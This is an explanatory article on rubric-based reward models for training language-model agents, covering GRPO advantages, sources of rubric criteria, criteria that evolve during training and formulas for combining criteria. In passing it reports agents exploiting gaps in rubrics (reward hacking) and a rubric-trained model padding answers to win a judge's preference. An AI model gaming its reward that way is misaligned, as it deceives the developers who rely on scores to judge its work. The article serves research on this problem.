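# Rubric-based reward models for open-ended agent tasks

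## What is a rubric-based reward model, and why do open-ended agent tasks need one?

A rubric-based reward model scores a piece of work against a written list of criteria and turns the results into a reward, a number used to train another AI model. Developers use these models when no program can mark the whole job right or wrong, as with a research report, a set of reconciled spreadsheets or a reply to a customer's complaint. The idea comes from education. The survey *The Rules of the Game* (2026) describes a teacher's rubric as a scoring guide that sets out which aspects of an answer count and what stronger and weaker performance on each looks like. Most research on training language models with rubrics dates from 2025 and 2026.

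### Agents, judges and criteria

An *agent* is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The tools may be a web search, a spreadsheet program or a company's refund system. The *trajectory* is the full record of an attempt, including the agent's reasoning, its actions, the tool results and the final output. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, because training treats it as a rule for choosing the next action given the trajectory so far.

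Reinforcement learning adjusts that rule by trial and error. The policy attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A *reward model* is a model that supplies the score. Developers can also use the score without any training, to pick the best of several attempts or to decide what an agent should revise. The scorer is often a *judge*, a language model prompted or trained to assess work. A judge acts as the reward model when its verdict is used as the reward.

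A *rubric* is the written list of criteria for one task or one type of task, usually with weights. A *criterion* is one item on the list, which the judge marks as met or not met, or scores on a short scale. The rubric is separate from the judge, since a judge can give an overall grade without a rubric and a person could apply the same rubric by hand.

In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require a rubric's criteria to be explicit, organised, separable from one another and open to independent, repeatable checking. Repeatable checking is the most demanding requirement. "The report is accurate" is explicit, but two careful judges could still disagree about it. They would have much less room to disagree about "The completion rate in the report equals the rate in the source rows". Chen and colleagues call a rubric made of such yes-or-no propositions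 *atomic*. An *analytic* rubric grades several dimensions of quality separately, and a *holistic* one gives a single overall judgement. They regard the holistic kind as a precursor of the rubric proper.

### Where automatic checking stops

Rewards are easy to obtain in mathematics and programming. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* for a method that keeps the usual training objective but replaces the reward model with a function that verifies the outcome. In the typical cases described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model must put its final answer to a maths problem in a box so that a rule can compare it with the known result, and a compiler runs its programs against test cases. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, a later DeepSeek model earned 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything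 else. DeepSeek used rules wherever it could, arguing that they are hard to manipulate.

The method needs an answer to check against, and office work seldom has one. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that builds rewards for agents with tools, and names two obstacles: many different solutions are acceptable, and quality depends on the trajectory, the state in which the agent leaves its environment, and the files it delivers. For example, an agent handling a refund request could send the customer a faultless closing message, but a test of that message alone would not detect that the refund never reached the payment system or that the agent opened another customer's account along the way.

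Feng and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that has to write a weekly report from a set of source files. The agent reports a completion rate of 92%, but the rate calculated from the source data is 78%.

A program that checks only whether the report file exists passes this work. A holistic judge, which reads the report and gives one general verdict, may pass it too, because a wrong figure in a tidy table looks exactly like a right one. Such verdicts also depend partly on presentation and on the order in which the judge sees the candidates. To catch the error, the judge or a program it runs has to recompute the rate from the rows. A criterion that requires this produces a verdict that includes both figures, which Feng and colleagues write as "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail".

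The example also shows that "verifiable" and "open-ended" describe parts of a task better than whole tasks. The completion rate can be checked by arithmetic, while deciding whether the report picks out the week's most important problem takes judgement, and both criteria belong in the same rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has its reward model extract a value for code to check when a criterion is verifiable, and assign credit by its own assessment when a criterion is "fuzzy". *AgentOmnia* (2026), which trains agents for a wide range of applications, sorts whole trajectories rather than individual criteria. A router sends each trajectory to rule-based checks, rubric scoring or both, depending on the data attached to the task. Rubrics therefore extend automatic checking more than they replace it, and a developer who leaves the completion rate to a judge's general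 impression gives up an automatic check that was already available.

### A number, a comparison or a written judgement

Reward models differ in what they put out, and the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, sorts them accordingly. The plainest design gives one number and no explanation. Its builders usually take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a layer that puts out a score. They often train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, with the loss

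−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where r⁺ is the score of the preferred answer, r⁻ that of the rejected one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores correspond to a 50% chance that the first answer is the better one; a lead of 2 points corresponds to about 88%. Only the difference enters the formula. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself, and certainly does not mean "seven tenths of the requirements met".

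A *pairwise* reward model takes two outputs and returns the better one. (A scalar model can also be trained on pairs, but in use it scores each output alone.) Pairwise comparison suits ranking, but it doesn't give a single output its own score. The number of pairs also grows quickly, so comparing every pair among eight attempts at a task takes 28 comparisons.

A *generative* reward model first writes text, such as a critique or a check of each claim, and then derives a score from that text. It may assess one output or compare two, so this design overlaps with the pairwise one. Liu and colleagues find that in some reasoning settings, generative models typically beat scalar models built on the same base model, especially at selecting among finished answers, though they usually take longer to run.

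Most rubric-based reward models are of this generative kind. The model receives the criteria along with the task and the output, or drafts the criteria itself. It then judges the output against the criteria, one by one or in a single pass, and combines the verdicts. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes the resulting reward as "decomposed and auditable". For the weekly report, a developer can see that the prose passed and the arithmetic failed. An overall mark of 7 out of 10 could describe either this report or a clumsily written one with correct figures, and the developer would want to fix the agent differently in each case.

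*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that a single overall verdict can hide a trade-off between completeness and focus. It compares a model trained on rubric rewards with the same model before that training, on 100 research questions in each of three runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judging whole answers, preferred the trained model's answer in 262 of the 300 pairs. But only 0–1% of those preferred answers passed a separate criterion on redundancy, compared with 35–42% for the untrained model. The trained model's science answers had become more complete, with coverage scores rising from 51.8 to 62.9, but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the added completeness to be worth the length, while a second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, did not. Both judges are models, so the result doesn't show which answers human readers would have preferred.

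This evidence also shows a weakness of rubrics, since the padded answers came from a model trained on one. Splitting a score into criteria exposes only the faults for which someone wrote a criterion. If the rubric for the weekly report has no item on the completion rate, the 92% still gets through, now with a list of passed criteria beside it. Liu and colleagues similarly note that when a generated rubric omits an important requirement, the reward can mislead however fluent the feedback is.

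### How the reward reaches the policy

The training method that most of this literature uses is *GRPO*, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the reward model scores each. GRPO then computes an *advantage* for every attempt:

A = (R − mean) / std,

where R is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the rewards in its group. A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and the size sets the strength of the push. Older methods train a second model to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, and for that reason, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, it often needs many more attempts per task.

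Suppose the agent writes the weekly report four times, and only the first and last attempts get the completion rate right. A check that recomputes the rate gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The file-exists check gives every attempt a 1, so no attempt scores above or below the group's mean.

| Attempt | Rate stated | Reward, file exists | Advantage | Reward, rate recomputed | Advantage |
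|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 92% | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 92% | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 78% | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

With the file-exists check, the policy learns nothing from this task. A holistic judge could do worse. If the two wrong reports looked better than the others and the judge passed only those two, the signs would flip and training would push the agent towards the wrong figure.

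Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify small differences in reward. Rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 yield the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. If the attempts differ only in length, a judge's slight but consistent preference for longer reports therefore affects training as much as a strong preference would. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists many later variants of GRPO that address its stability, its biases and how it samples attempts.

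Plain GRPO also gives the same advantage to every token (a word or part of a word) that the agent produced in a trajectory. In attempt 2, the agent may have opened the right file, filtered out the wrong rows and then written a clear summary. The two good steps receive the same −1 as the filtering mistake. *Dr.Credit* (2026) addresses this problem in training research agents, where all the intermediate turns share the advantage of the final report, and *ARCO* (2026) calls such signals too coarse to credit single steps. One response is to use process rewards, which score how the agent worked as well as what it delivered.

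### From learned preferences to written criteria

Reinforcement learning from human feedback became the usual way to align chatbots from about 2022. People compared pairs of answers, a scalar reward model learned to predict their choices, and developers trained the policy against its scores. The standard of quality was contained in the reward model's parameters, where nobody could read or edit it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the use of written standards to Constitutional AI (2022) and Rule Based Rewards (2024). Constitutional AI used one fixed set of written principles to guide a model's feedback on all inputs, while Rule Based Rewards used combinations of plain-language rules directly as rewards for safe behaviour. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3 still relied on a learned reward model for work such as creative writing.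 Its developers trained the reward model on data that included the reasoning behind each reward, hoping to make it harder to exploit.

From 2025, criteria written for the individual task became the training signal. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made verifiable rewards famous that year, had shown both their strength and their limit. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since revised), its developers used rule-based rewards to train reasoning and added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the last stage. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used prompt-specific criteria instead of learned preference rewards. By January 2026, developers were using this approach to train released models. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a model family from the French company Mistral, describes a GRPO stage for chat, instruction-following and open-ended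 reasoning in which a judge checks each attempt against atomic criteria and the reward is the fraction satisfied. In July 2026, AgentOmnia applied rubric scoring to long agent trajectories, using general criteria for all tasks and additional criteria for each particular task, though in its experiments the developers converted the rubric rewards to 0 or 1 before training on them.

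## Who writes the criteria, and should they change during training?

The source of a rubric's criteria largely determines what the agent can learn from it. Developers use four sources: domain experts, a language model given only the task, a language model also given the agent's attempts, and a generator trained on human preferences.

### Experts, and models that read only the task

Human-written criteria are the usual standard of comparison, and they are expensive. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,864 science and mathematics questions for which experts had written 33,554 criteria, or 18 per question. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one trained on the human-written criteria and the other on criteria that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote for the same questions. The model trained on human-written criteria did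 better on seven of nine measures, scoring 39.2 against 37.1 on held-out expert questions. Answers to those questions were also graded against human-written criteria, which may favour that model, but it also had the higher win rate when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge.

Experts can't foresee every way an answer may go wrong, and they tend to describe desired qualities more than faults. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a chemistry rubric that awards points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that adds an accurate but useless remark about solubility still gets full marks.

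A model that reads only the task can write a rubric in a single call, but it tends to miss specialist detail. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models capture some of the broad intent of human rubrics but not their fine-grained, clinically grounded criteria, and that showing the model rubrics from similar questions helped. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), criteria written with a reference answer consistently made better training rewards than criteria written without one. However, a good reference answer takes an expert's time, which reduces the time saved by having a model write the rubric.

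### What makes a rubric valid

Ding (2026), in *ADARUBRIC*, has a model generate one rubric for each type of agent task. The rubric consists of dimensions, usually five, each with a weight and written descriptions of five score levels. Ding calls it valid if it meets four conditions:

- **Relevance:** every dimension follows from what success means in this task.
- **No overlap:** no two dimensions measure the same thing.
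- **Completeness:** together they cover the task's key aspects.
- **Calibrated anchors:** the level descriptions put broken work at 1, acceptable work at 3 and exemplary work at 5.

If a rubric fails on any of these, the weekly report with the wrong completion rate can score too high. An irrelevant dimension, such as friendly tone, lets pleasant wording make up for bad arithmetic. If "figures are accurate" and "numbers match the source files" each carry a fifth of the weight, one wrong figure lowers the score twice as much as a missed problem in the project. If no dimension covers accuracy, the false 92% doesn't lower the score; *RubricArmor* (2026) counts such omissions among the openings for reward hacking. If level 3 reads "most figures are correct", a report with nine correct figures and a false completion rate is scored as acceptable.

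Ding's software checks that the dimension names differ enough in meaning, that the weights add up to 1 and that all five levels have a description. It can't check whether the dimensions are relevant or complete, or whether the levels are calibrated, for example whether level 3 describes acceptable work. Five domain experts therefore rated rubrics for 60 tasks on a five-point scale. The generated rubrics scored 4.3 for relevance, 4.2 for lack of overlap and 4.1 for completeness, compared with 4.6, 4.4 and 4.5 for rubrics designed by experts. A generic rubric of helpfulness, safety and fluency scored 1.6 for completeness. The experts did not rate calibration.

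Reusing one rubric for a whole type of task cuts the cost of generating rubrics by more than 95%. But a general rubric for weekly reports can't include a figure specific to one report, such as 78%. The generated rubrics also sometimes lacked specialised dimensions that experts included, such as how a web agent handles CAPTCHAs or rate limits.

### Criteria drawn from the agent's attempts

A model that reads what the agent did can find requirements missing from the rubric. In Rezaei and colleagues' method, o3-mini compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version, eight pairs per question. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover, turns them into weighted criteria and merges duplicates. The method then adds them to the human-written criteria for that training step.

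Their argument for adding criteria rests on a bound:

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √E[‖∇ log π‖²] · ‖w_I‖₁

Here g_U is the training update that a complete rubric would produce, g_R is the update from the rubric in use, and ‖w_I‖₁ is the total weight of the missing criteria. The square root depends only on the policy. The less weight is missing, the closer g_R must be to g_U. The result assumes that quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria and that each added criterion belongs to the true set, so it doesn't justify adding irrelevant criteria that a generator invents.

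Training with the added criteria raised the score on held-out expert questions from 39.2 to 41.5. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model compares answers to everyday requests, rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, but with a correction for answer length it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%.

Attempts at a task can also improve its rubric before training starts. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates several rubrics for a task, keeps the one that best separates example responses, and uses each criterion's pass rate to decide what to add or prune. Scores from these rubrics aligned with scores from expert-written rubrics 9% better than scores from the best competing automatic method did.

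Reading attempts to write the criteria requires extra model calls, at every step if the criteria change during training. It can also miss errors that all the attempts share. Rezaei and colleagues instruct o3-mini to base each new criterion on one of the two responses and not on its own knowledge. If every attempt at the weekly report gives the same wrong figure of 92%, comparing the attempts can't reveal the error.

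### DR Tulu's evolving rubrics

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) also bring in outside evidence in *DR Tulu*. DR Tulu-8B is an open model for deep research, the task of searching many sources and writing a long answer with citations. The team first fine-tuned it on about 16,000 GPT-5 trajectories, then used GRPO with rubrics that change during training.

Before training, a program searches the web for each question and gives the results to a language model, GPT-4.1, which writes an initial set of criteria that applies throughout training. At every training step, the policy makes several attempts at the question. GPT-4.1 reads these attempts, the search results retrieved during them, and the existing criteria. It then adds positive criteria for strengths or relevant facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative criteria for bad behavior, such as copying retrieved text word for word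 to make the citations look precise. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then scores each final answer on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1.

Finally, to keep the list short, the program deletes any added criterion on which all attempts received the same score, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and retains a fixed number from the top. For example, if four attempts at a weekly report all name the right week, that criterion has a standard deviation of 0 and the program deletes it. A criterion on the completion rate with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it ranks above one on the main problem of the week with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, whose standard deviation is about 0.22. A criterion about the colour of the headings could also reach 0.5, because standard deviation measures only how much the scores differ, not whether the difference matters.

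Shao and colleagues tested the result on four benchmarks, all with human-written or human-verified rubrics: SQAv2 (summaries of scientific literature), HealthBench (medical questions), ResearchQA (scholarly questions) and DeepResearch Bench (general research reports).

| System | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
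| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA (uses Claude Sonnet) | 87.7 | 32.0 | 75.0 | 36.1 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 69.8 | 38.0 | 74.3 | 46.3 | 57.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B (open) | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |

An 8-billion-parameter model that costs about $0.002 per question scores about the same on average as OpenAI Deep Research, which costs $1.80. The smaller model's lead comes entirely from SQAv2, which rewards citations, and OpenAI Deep Research is ahead on the other three benchmarks. Tongyi DeepResearch supplies no citations, which explains much of its low SQAv2 score. The commercial systems date from 2025, and some of their scores come from samples of 100 questions.

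Reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's scores by 6.4 to 16.0 points, depending on the benchmark, but most of that gain doesn't depend on changing the criteria during training. When Shao and colleagues trained with the initial criteria alone, the average score was at most 2 points lower, although the gap was still widening as training continued.

They also compared fixed rubrics from different sources by training for 500 steps from a checkpoint that averaged 54.7. The average rose to 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with criteria written without a search, and 56.7 with criteria written after a search.

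### Generators trained on human preferences

People find it easier to choose between two reports than to write a rubric for judging them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such choices to train a model that writes rubrics. The researchers collected 5,651 pairs of research reports, with both reports in a pair answering the same question. Three experts from a group of sixteen, all with at least a master's degree, compared each pair, and the majority decided which report was better.

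The generator reads only the question and writes a weighted rubric. A judge uses the rubric to score two reports, one of which people preferred. The generator receives +1 if the preferred report scores higher and −1 otherwise. A second reward comes from a language model that assesses whether the rubric is coherent and covers the question, and the generator loses a point if the rubric is malformed. GRPO trains the generator on the combined reward.

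Rubrics from the best generator identified the preferred report in 65.68% of held-out pairs. Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote when simply prompted did so in 60.80%, and a general rubric written by people in 48.78%, which is no better than chance. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling. Rubrics could score higher, though, because the test labels are majority votes, which are less noisy than a single expert's choice.

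The new rubrics also worked as training rewards. Lv and colleagues trained Tongyi DeepResearch in their own workflow, where it scored 41.8 on DeepResearch Bench before training. Training with rubrics from GPT-5 raised the score to 43.4, and training with rubrics from the trained generator raised it to 49.3. The benchmark's model judges graded the reports, so the 7.5-point gain does not show that people prefer the new reports by a similar margin.

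The experts only have to do their work once, after which the generator can write rubrics for any number of new questions. The main gap is in the generator's training data. Lv and colleagues removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them, so that the remaining pairs would be hard to tell apart. The generator therefore had little chance to learn that a rubric should catch a wrong completion rate. A rubric can also receive its +1 when it ranks a pair correctly for poor reasons, because nobody labelled the individual criteria.

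### Evidence trees

The methods described so far start with a question and then work out how to judge the answer. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gathers evidence first, then uses it to write the question and the criteria together. It picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and turns it into a broad question. A language model splits the question into narrower ones and keeps those that the retrieved documents can answer. Repeating this to a depth of three gives an *evidence tree* of about 55 questions, each with its supporting documents. The model then works up from the narrowest questions to write a research task and an average of seven criteria for judging the answer. Factual criteria cite the documents that support them, while logical criteria require comparison or synthesis. GPT-5.1 checks each result, and it revised more than nine in ten.

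Zhu and colleagues produced 9,064 tasks with rubrics that never change. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 68.3 on SQAv2, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench, while a DR Tulu checkpoint averaged 68.2. The model took 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and the checkpoint took 9,700. Part of that difference comes from searching a local document collection instead of the live web, so the number of attempts is a fairer measure. The checkpoint used 6.8 times as many. DR Tulu's final version, trained for 27,000 GPU-hours, has published scores that average 69.8 on the same benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues reached 69.4 by doubling their pool of tasks.

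A direct test of the rubrics compared 750 reports with copies in which three to five facts had been replaced with plausible errors. Evidence-tree rubrics scored the original above the corrupted copy in 93.87% of cases, compared with 86.80% for rubrics written from the question and a search. In a short training comparison on identical questions, training with evidence-tree rubrics gave an average score of 67.1, compared with 64.8 for criteria written without a search and 63.3 for criteria written after one. In DR Tulu's experiment, criteria written after a search did better than those written without one, so searching first does not reliably improve results by itself.

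An evidence tree can't supply a rubric for a task that already exists, such as a customer's request. The tasks also reflect the document collection more than what users ask for, and Zhu and colleagues expect weaker coverage of clinical, legal and private company work.

### Saturation

A criterion is *saturated* when every attempt in a group fully meets it. Under GRPO, such a criterion adds the same amount to every reward, so it doesn't help distinguish the attempts. Suppose four weekly reports score 1, 0, 0 and 1 on a check of the completion rate, and the rubric then gains a second criterion of equal weight that all four meet. The rewards become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, but the advantages remain +1, −1, −1 and +1. In versions of GRPO that skip the division by the standard deviation, the saturated criterion does weaken training, because it shrinks the advantages from ±0.5 to ±0.25. Once every criterion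 is saturated, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace only the saturated criteria as they train a small model to write video scripts. In one case, all eight attempts at a ghost story met the criterion of containing every element the user had asked for, so GPT-5.4 replaced it with one on whether the ending explains the earlier clues. A script that revealed the ghost to be "a fear of failure", without explaining the supernatural events, then scored zero.

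A criterion that every attempt fails also has a standard deviation of 0. DR Tulu deletes such a criterion if it was added during training, but Tian and colleagues keep it because it may mark a requirement that the policy has yet to learn. For example, if all four weekly reports give the completion rate as 92%, they all fail the check on that rate, and Tian and colleagues' rule keeps the check.

A saturated criterion is still somewhat useful because it would separate attempts again if the policy regressed. Tian and colleagues found that later scripts still largely met the retired requirements. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) addresses a related risk, that new criteria may separate attempts but be irrelevant. It rewards the criterion writer for the share of its criteria whose scores both vary across attempts and correlate with correct final answers,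 a test that can't be applied to open-ended tasks.

### Should the criteria change?

The best evidence for changing criteria during training comes from Tian and colleagues. Fixed criteria for each request gave an average of 71.98 on twelve unchanging evaluation metrics, while replacing saturated criteria with new ones aimed at observed flaws gave 75.80. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded the final scripts, which could have inflated the gain. But five doctoral students who compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing their origin also preferred those from the evolving criteria, by 38 to 13, with nine pairs undecided.

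Fixed criteria can also stop matching an agent's current faults. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) studies an agent that repeatedly revises its own *harness*, the software around the language model. With a fixed rubric, the agent improved on the tasks it practised on, but the rubric covered fewer of its remaining failures over time, and the gains carried over less well to new tasks. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the criterion writer alongside the policy. The share of criteria that state a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. Such criteria are easier to check, but they don't necessarily separate good work from bad any better.

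Changing the criteria during training does not always improve results. Tian and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's method to script writing, without its web search, and it scored 70.37, lower than the fixed criteria. An earlier method that rewrites one rubric shared by all requests scored 71.61, while its fixed counterpart scored 72.81. Both methods can discard or alter criteria that still distinguish between attempts.

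The main argument for a fixed rubric is that when the rubric changes along with the policy, a higher score may reflect a new standard instead of a better agent, as Chen and colleagues point out. A fixed rubric can also be inspected once, before any training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and the Reward Engine system both use fixed rubrics. A model writes a weighted rubric from the prompt alone, and a second model writes small programs to check requirements such as a word limit or a compulsory heading. The rubric and programs stay the same for every attempt. At scoring time, the judge adds an overall mark for qualities that the separate criteria miss.

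In a controlled test with one 7-billion-parameter model, the frozen rubric raised the average over three benchmarks from 40.3 to 47.2. Adding the overall mark brought it to 47.8, and adding the programs brought it to 49.9. The programs check only surface features, so they can check a 500-word limit but can't determine the true completion rate. Weng and colleagues varied the parts of the reward but kept the criteria fixed, so the test doesn't show whether freezing them lowers scores.

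Developers can solve the measurement problem simply by keeping the evaluation criteria fixed while the training criteria change. Rezaei and colleagues do this with held-out human-written rubrics, and Tian and colleagues do it with their twelve metrics. Developers can then no longer use the training reward to measure progress, but it is a poor measure anyway. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean a higher benchmark score.

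Stale criteria are harder to deal with, but new tasks can help as well as new criteria. Zhu and colleagues' model stopped improving, and sometimes got worse, after about one pass through its 9,000 tasks. With 18,000 tasks and the rubrics still fixed, it kept improving for twice as many steps. A developer who can produce new tasks cheaply can therefore replace the tasks instead of the rubrics. A company with only a few hundred real customer complaints to train on doesn't have that option, so it has more reason to let the criteria change.

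## How are many criteria turned into one reward, and what do penalties do?

GRPO needs one reward per attempt, so a developer has to choose a formula that combines a list of verdicts into a single number. The choice matters most when an attempt has a fault. For example, if a weekly report covers everything but includes an invented figure, common formulas rank it anywhere from best to tied for worst.

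### Four formulas for the same verdicts

Suppose the rubric for the weekly report has three positive criteria: the report gives the right completion rate (weight 5), identifies the week's main problem (weight 3) and lists next week's tasks (weight 2). The rubric also has a *penalty criterion*, which describes a fault and lowers the reward if the report has it. Here the fault is a figure that appears nowhere in the source files, and the criterion has a weight of 5.

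In the formulas below, P is the total weight of the positive criteria that the report meets, and W is the total weight of all positive criteria, here 10. F is the total weight of the faults in the report, and V is the total weight of all listed faults, here 5.

| Method | Reward | What a fault does |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | P / W | Nothing |
| Signed weights | (P + V − F) / (W + V) | Forfeits credit that a clean report earns |
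| Penalty-only term | (P − F) / W | Costs points, while avoiding it earns none |
| Gate | P / W if no fault is present, otherwise 0 | Overrides everything else |

The first formula, the *normalised weighted sum*, divides by W to put tasks with long and short rubrics on the same scale. Signed weights extend this formula by giving the fault a weight of −5. The raw sum then runs from −5 to 10, and the formula shifts and shrinks it to fit between 0 and 1.

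Four attempts at the report show how the methods differ:

| Attempt | Points earned | Invented figure | Positive-only | Signed | Penalty-only | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-finished, clean | 5 | No | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half-finished, faulty | 5 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | No | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete, faulty | 10 | Yes | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |

Positive-only scoring gives the two half-finished reports the same reward and ranks the complete report with the invented figure first. None of the four methods penalizes a fault that the rubric doesn't list, and agents learn to exploit such gaps.

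Signed and penalty-only scoring separate the two half-finished reports, but they tie the clean one with the complete faulty report and the faulty one with the empty report. Both ties occur because the penalty weight of 5 makes one invented figure cancel exactly one correct completion rate. A manager who prefers the clean half-finished report to the complete faulty one needs a weight above 5. With the gate, only the clean half-finished report earns any points, so the complete faulty report ties with the empty one.

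### Rewarding avoidance or punishing the fault

Signed weights look too generous, since an empty report gets 0.33 for containing no invented figures. Under GRPO this makes no difference. For a fixed rubric, each signed score is a linear rescaling of the penalty-only score:

signed = W / (W + V) × penalty-only + V / (W + V)

With the weights above, that is two-thirds of the penalty-only score plus one-third. The added third raises every attempt and the group's mean equally, so it drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean. The factor of two-thirds shrinks the differences and the standard deviation equally, so it drops out in the division. The advantages are therefore identical:

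| Attempt | Advantage, positive-only | Advantage, signed or penalty-only | Advantage, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-finished, clean | 0 | +1 | +1.73 |
| Half-finished, faulty | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Empty | −1.41 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Complete, faulty | +1.41 | +1 | −0.58 |

Clipping is one exception to this equivalence. A report that earns 2 points and contains the fault has a penalty-only score of −0.3. If the developer sets a floor of 0, that score becomes 0, the same as an empty report's. The signed formula still scores the report lower, at 0.13 against 0.33 for the empty report.

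Mixing the rubric score with another term also breaks the equivalence. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.2 from the scores of reports that are too long. That equals 2 rubric points on the penalty-only scale but 3 on the signed scale. The two scales also differ in versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation. There, the advantages are ±0.25 with penalty-only scores and ±0.17 with signed ones, so the signed scores train the model more weakly.

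The free credit also matters outside GRPO. A developer who fine-tunes on every attempt that scores above 0.3 would include the empty report under the signed formula but exclude it under the penalty-only one.

### *Rubrics as Rewards*: a formula or the judge's own weighing

*Rubrics as Rewards*, from the data company Scale AI, tests whether a program or the judge should combine the criteria into one reward. In the *explicit* version, the judge marks each criterion separately as met or not met, and a program computes the normalised weighted sum. In the *implicit* version, the judge reads the answer alongside the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. A verifiable reward, such as a check on a maths answer, is the explicit version with a single criterion.

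The explicit version turns each criterion's label into a number: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a *pitfall*, a common or dangerous mistake. The researchers word pitfalls as things a good answer avoids, so an answer that avoids them earns credit, as it does with signed weights. If a rubric had one criterion of each kind, an empty answer that avoided the pitfall would score 0.9 / 2.9, or 0.31.

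A pitfall's wording has to match the sign of its weight, and this is easy to get wrong. Two sample rubrics in the paper each include a pitfall with a weight of −1. The medical pitfall describes a fault (failing to mention the risks of correcting a patient's acidosis too quickly), but the chemistry one describes good behaviour (not making a certain false assumption about solubility). If a judge marked both literally and a program applied the same sign to them, the program would reward the fault in one of them.

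For the main experiments, the team assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers, averaging 7.5 criteria per question. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with 16 attempts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

The implicit version did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, it scored up to 31% higher than a model trained on the judge's 1-to-10 marks without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it scored 7% higher. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 would count as 31%.

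GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the larger gain may come from the model learning that judge's preferences. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is more convincing. Using the same rubric for every question worked worse than using question-specific rubrics because it missed what each question required.

The researchers found the explicit version easier to interpret but more brittle, with weights that are hard to tune. The weekly report shows a possible reason. Under the fixed weights, a report with the wrong completion rate can still earn 0.5 from its other criteria, whether the rate is off by one point or fourteen. A judge that weighs the whole list could give the report that is off by fourteen points 2 out of 10, but the developer would have no record of how much the wrong rate contributed to that score. The researchers leave the choice between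 the two versions to the developer.

A second set of experiments used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Implicit, model-written rubric without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Implicit, human-written rubric | 34.8% |
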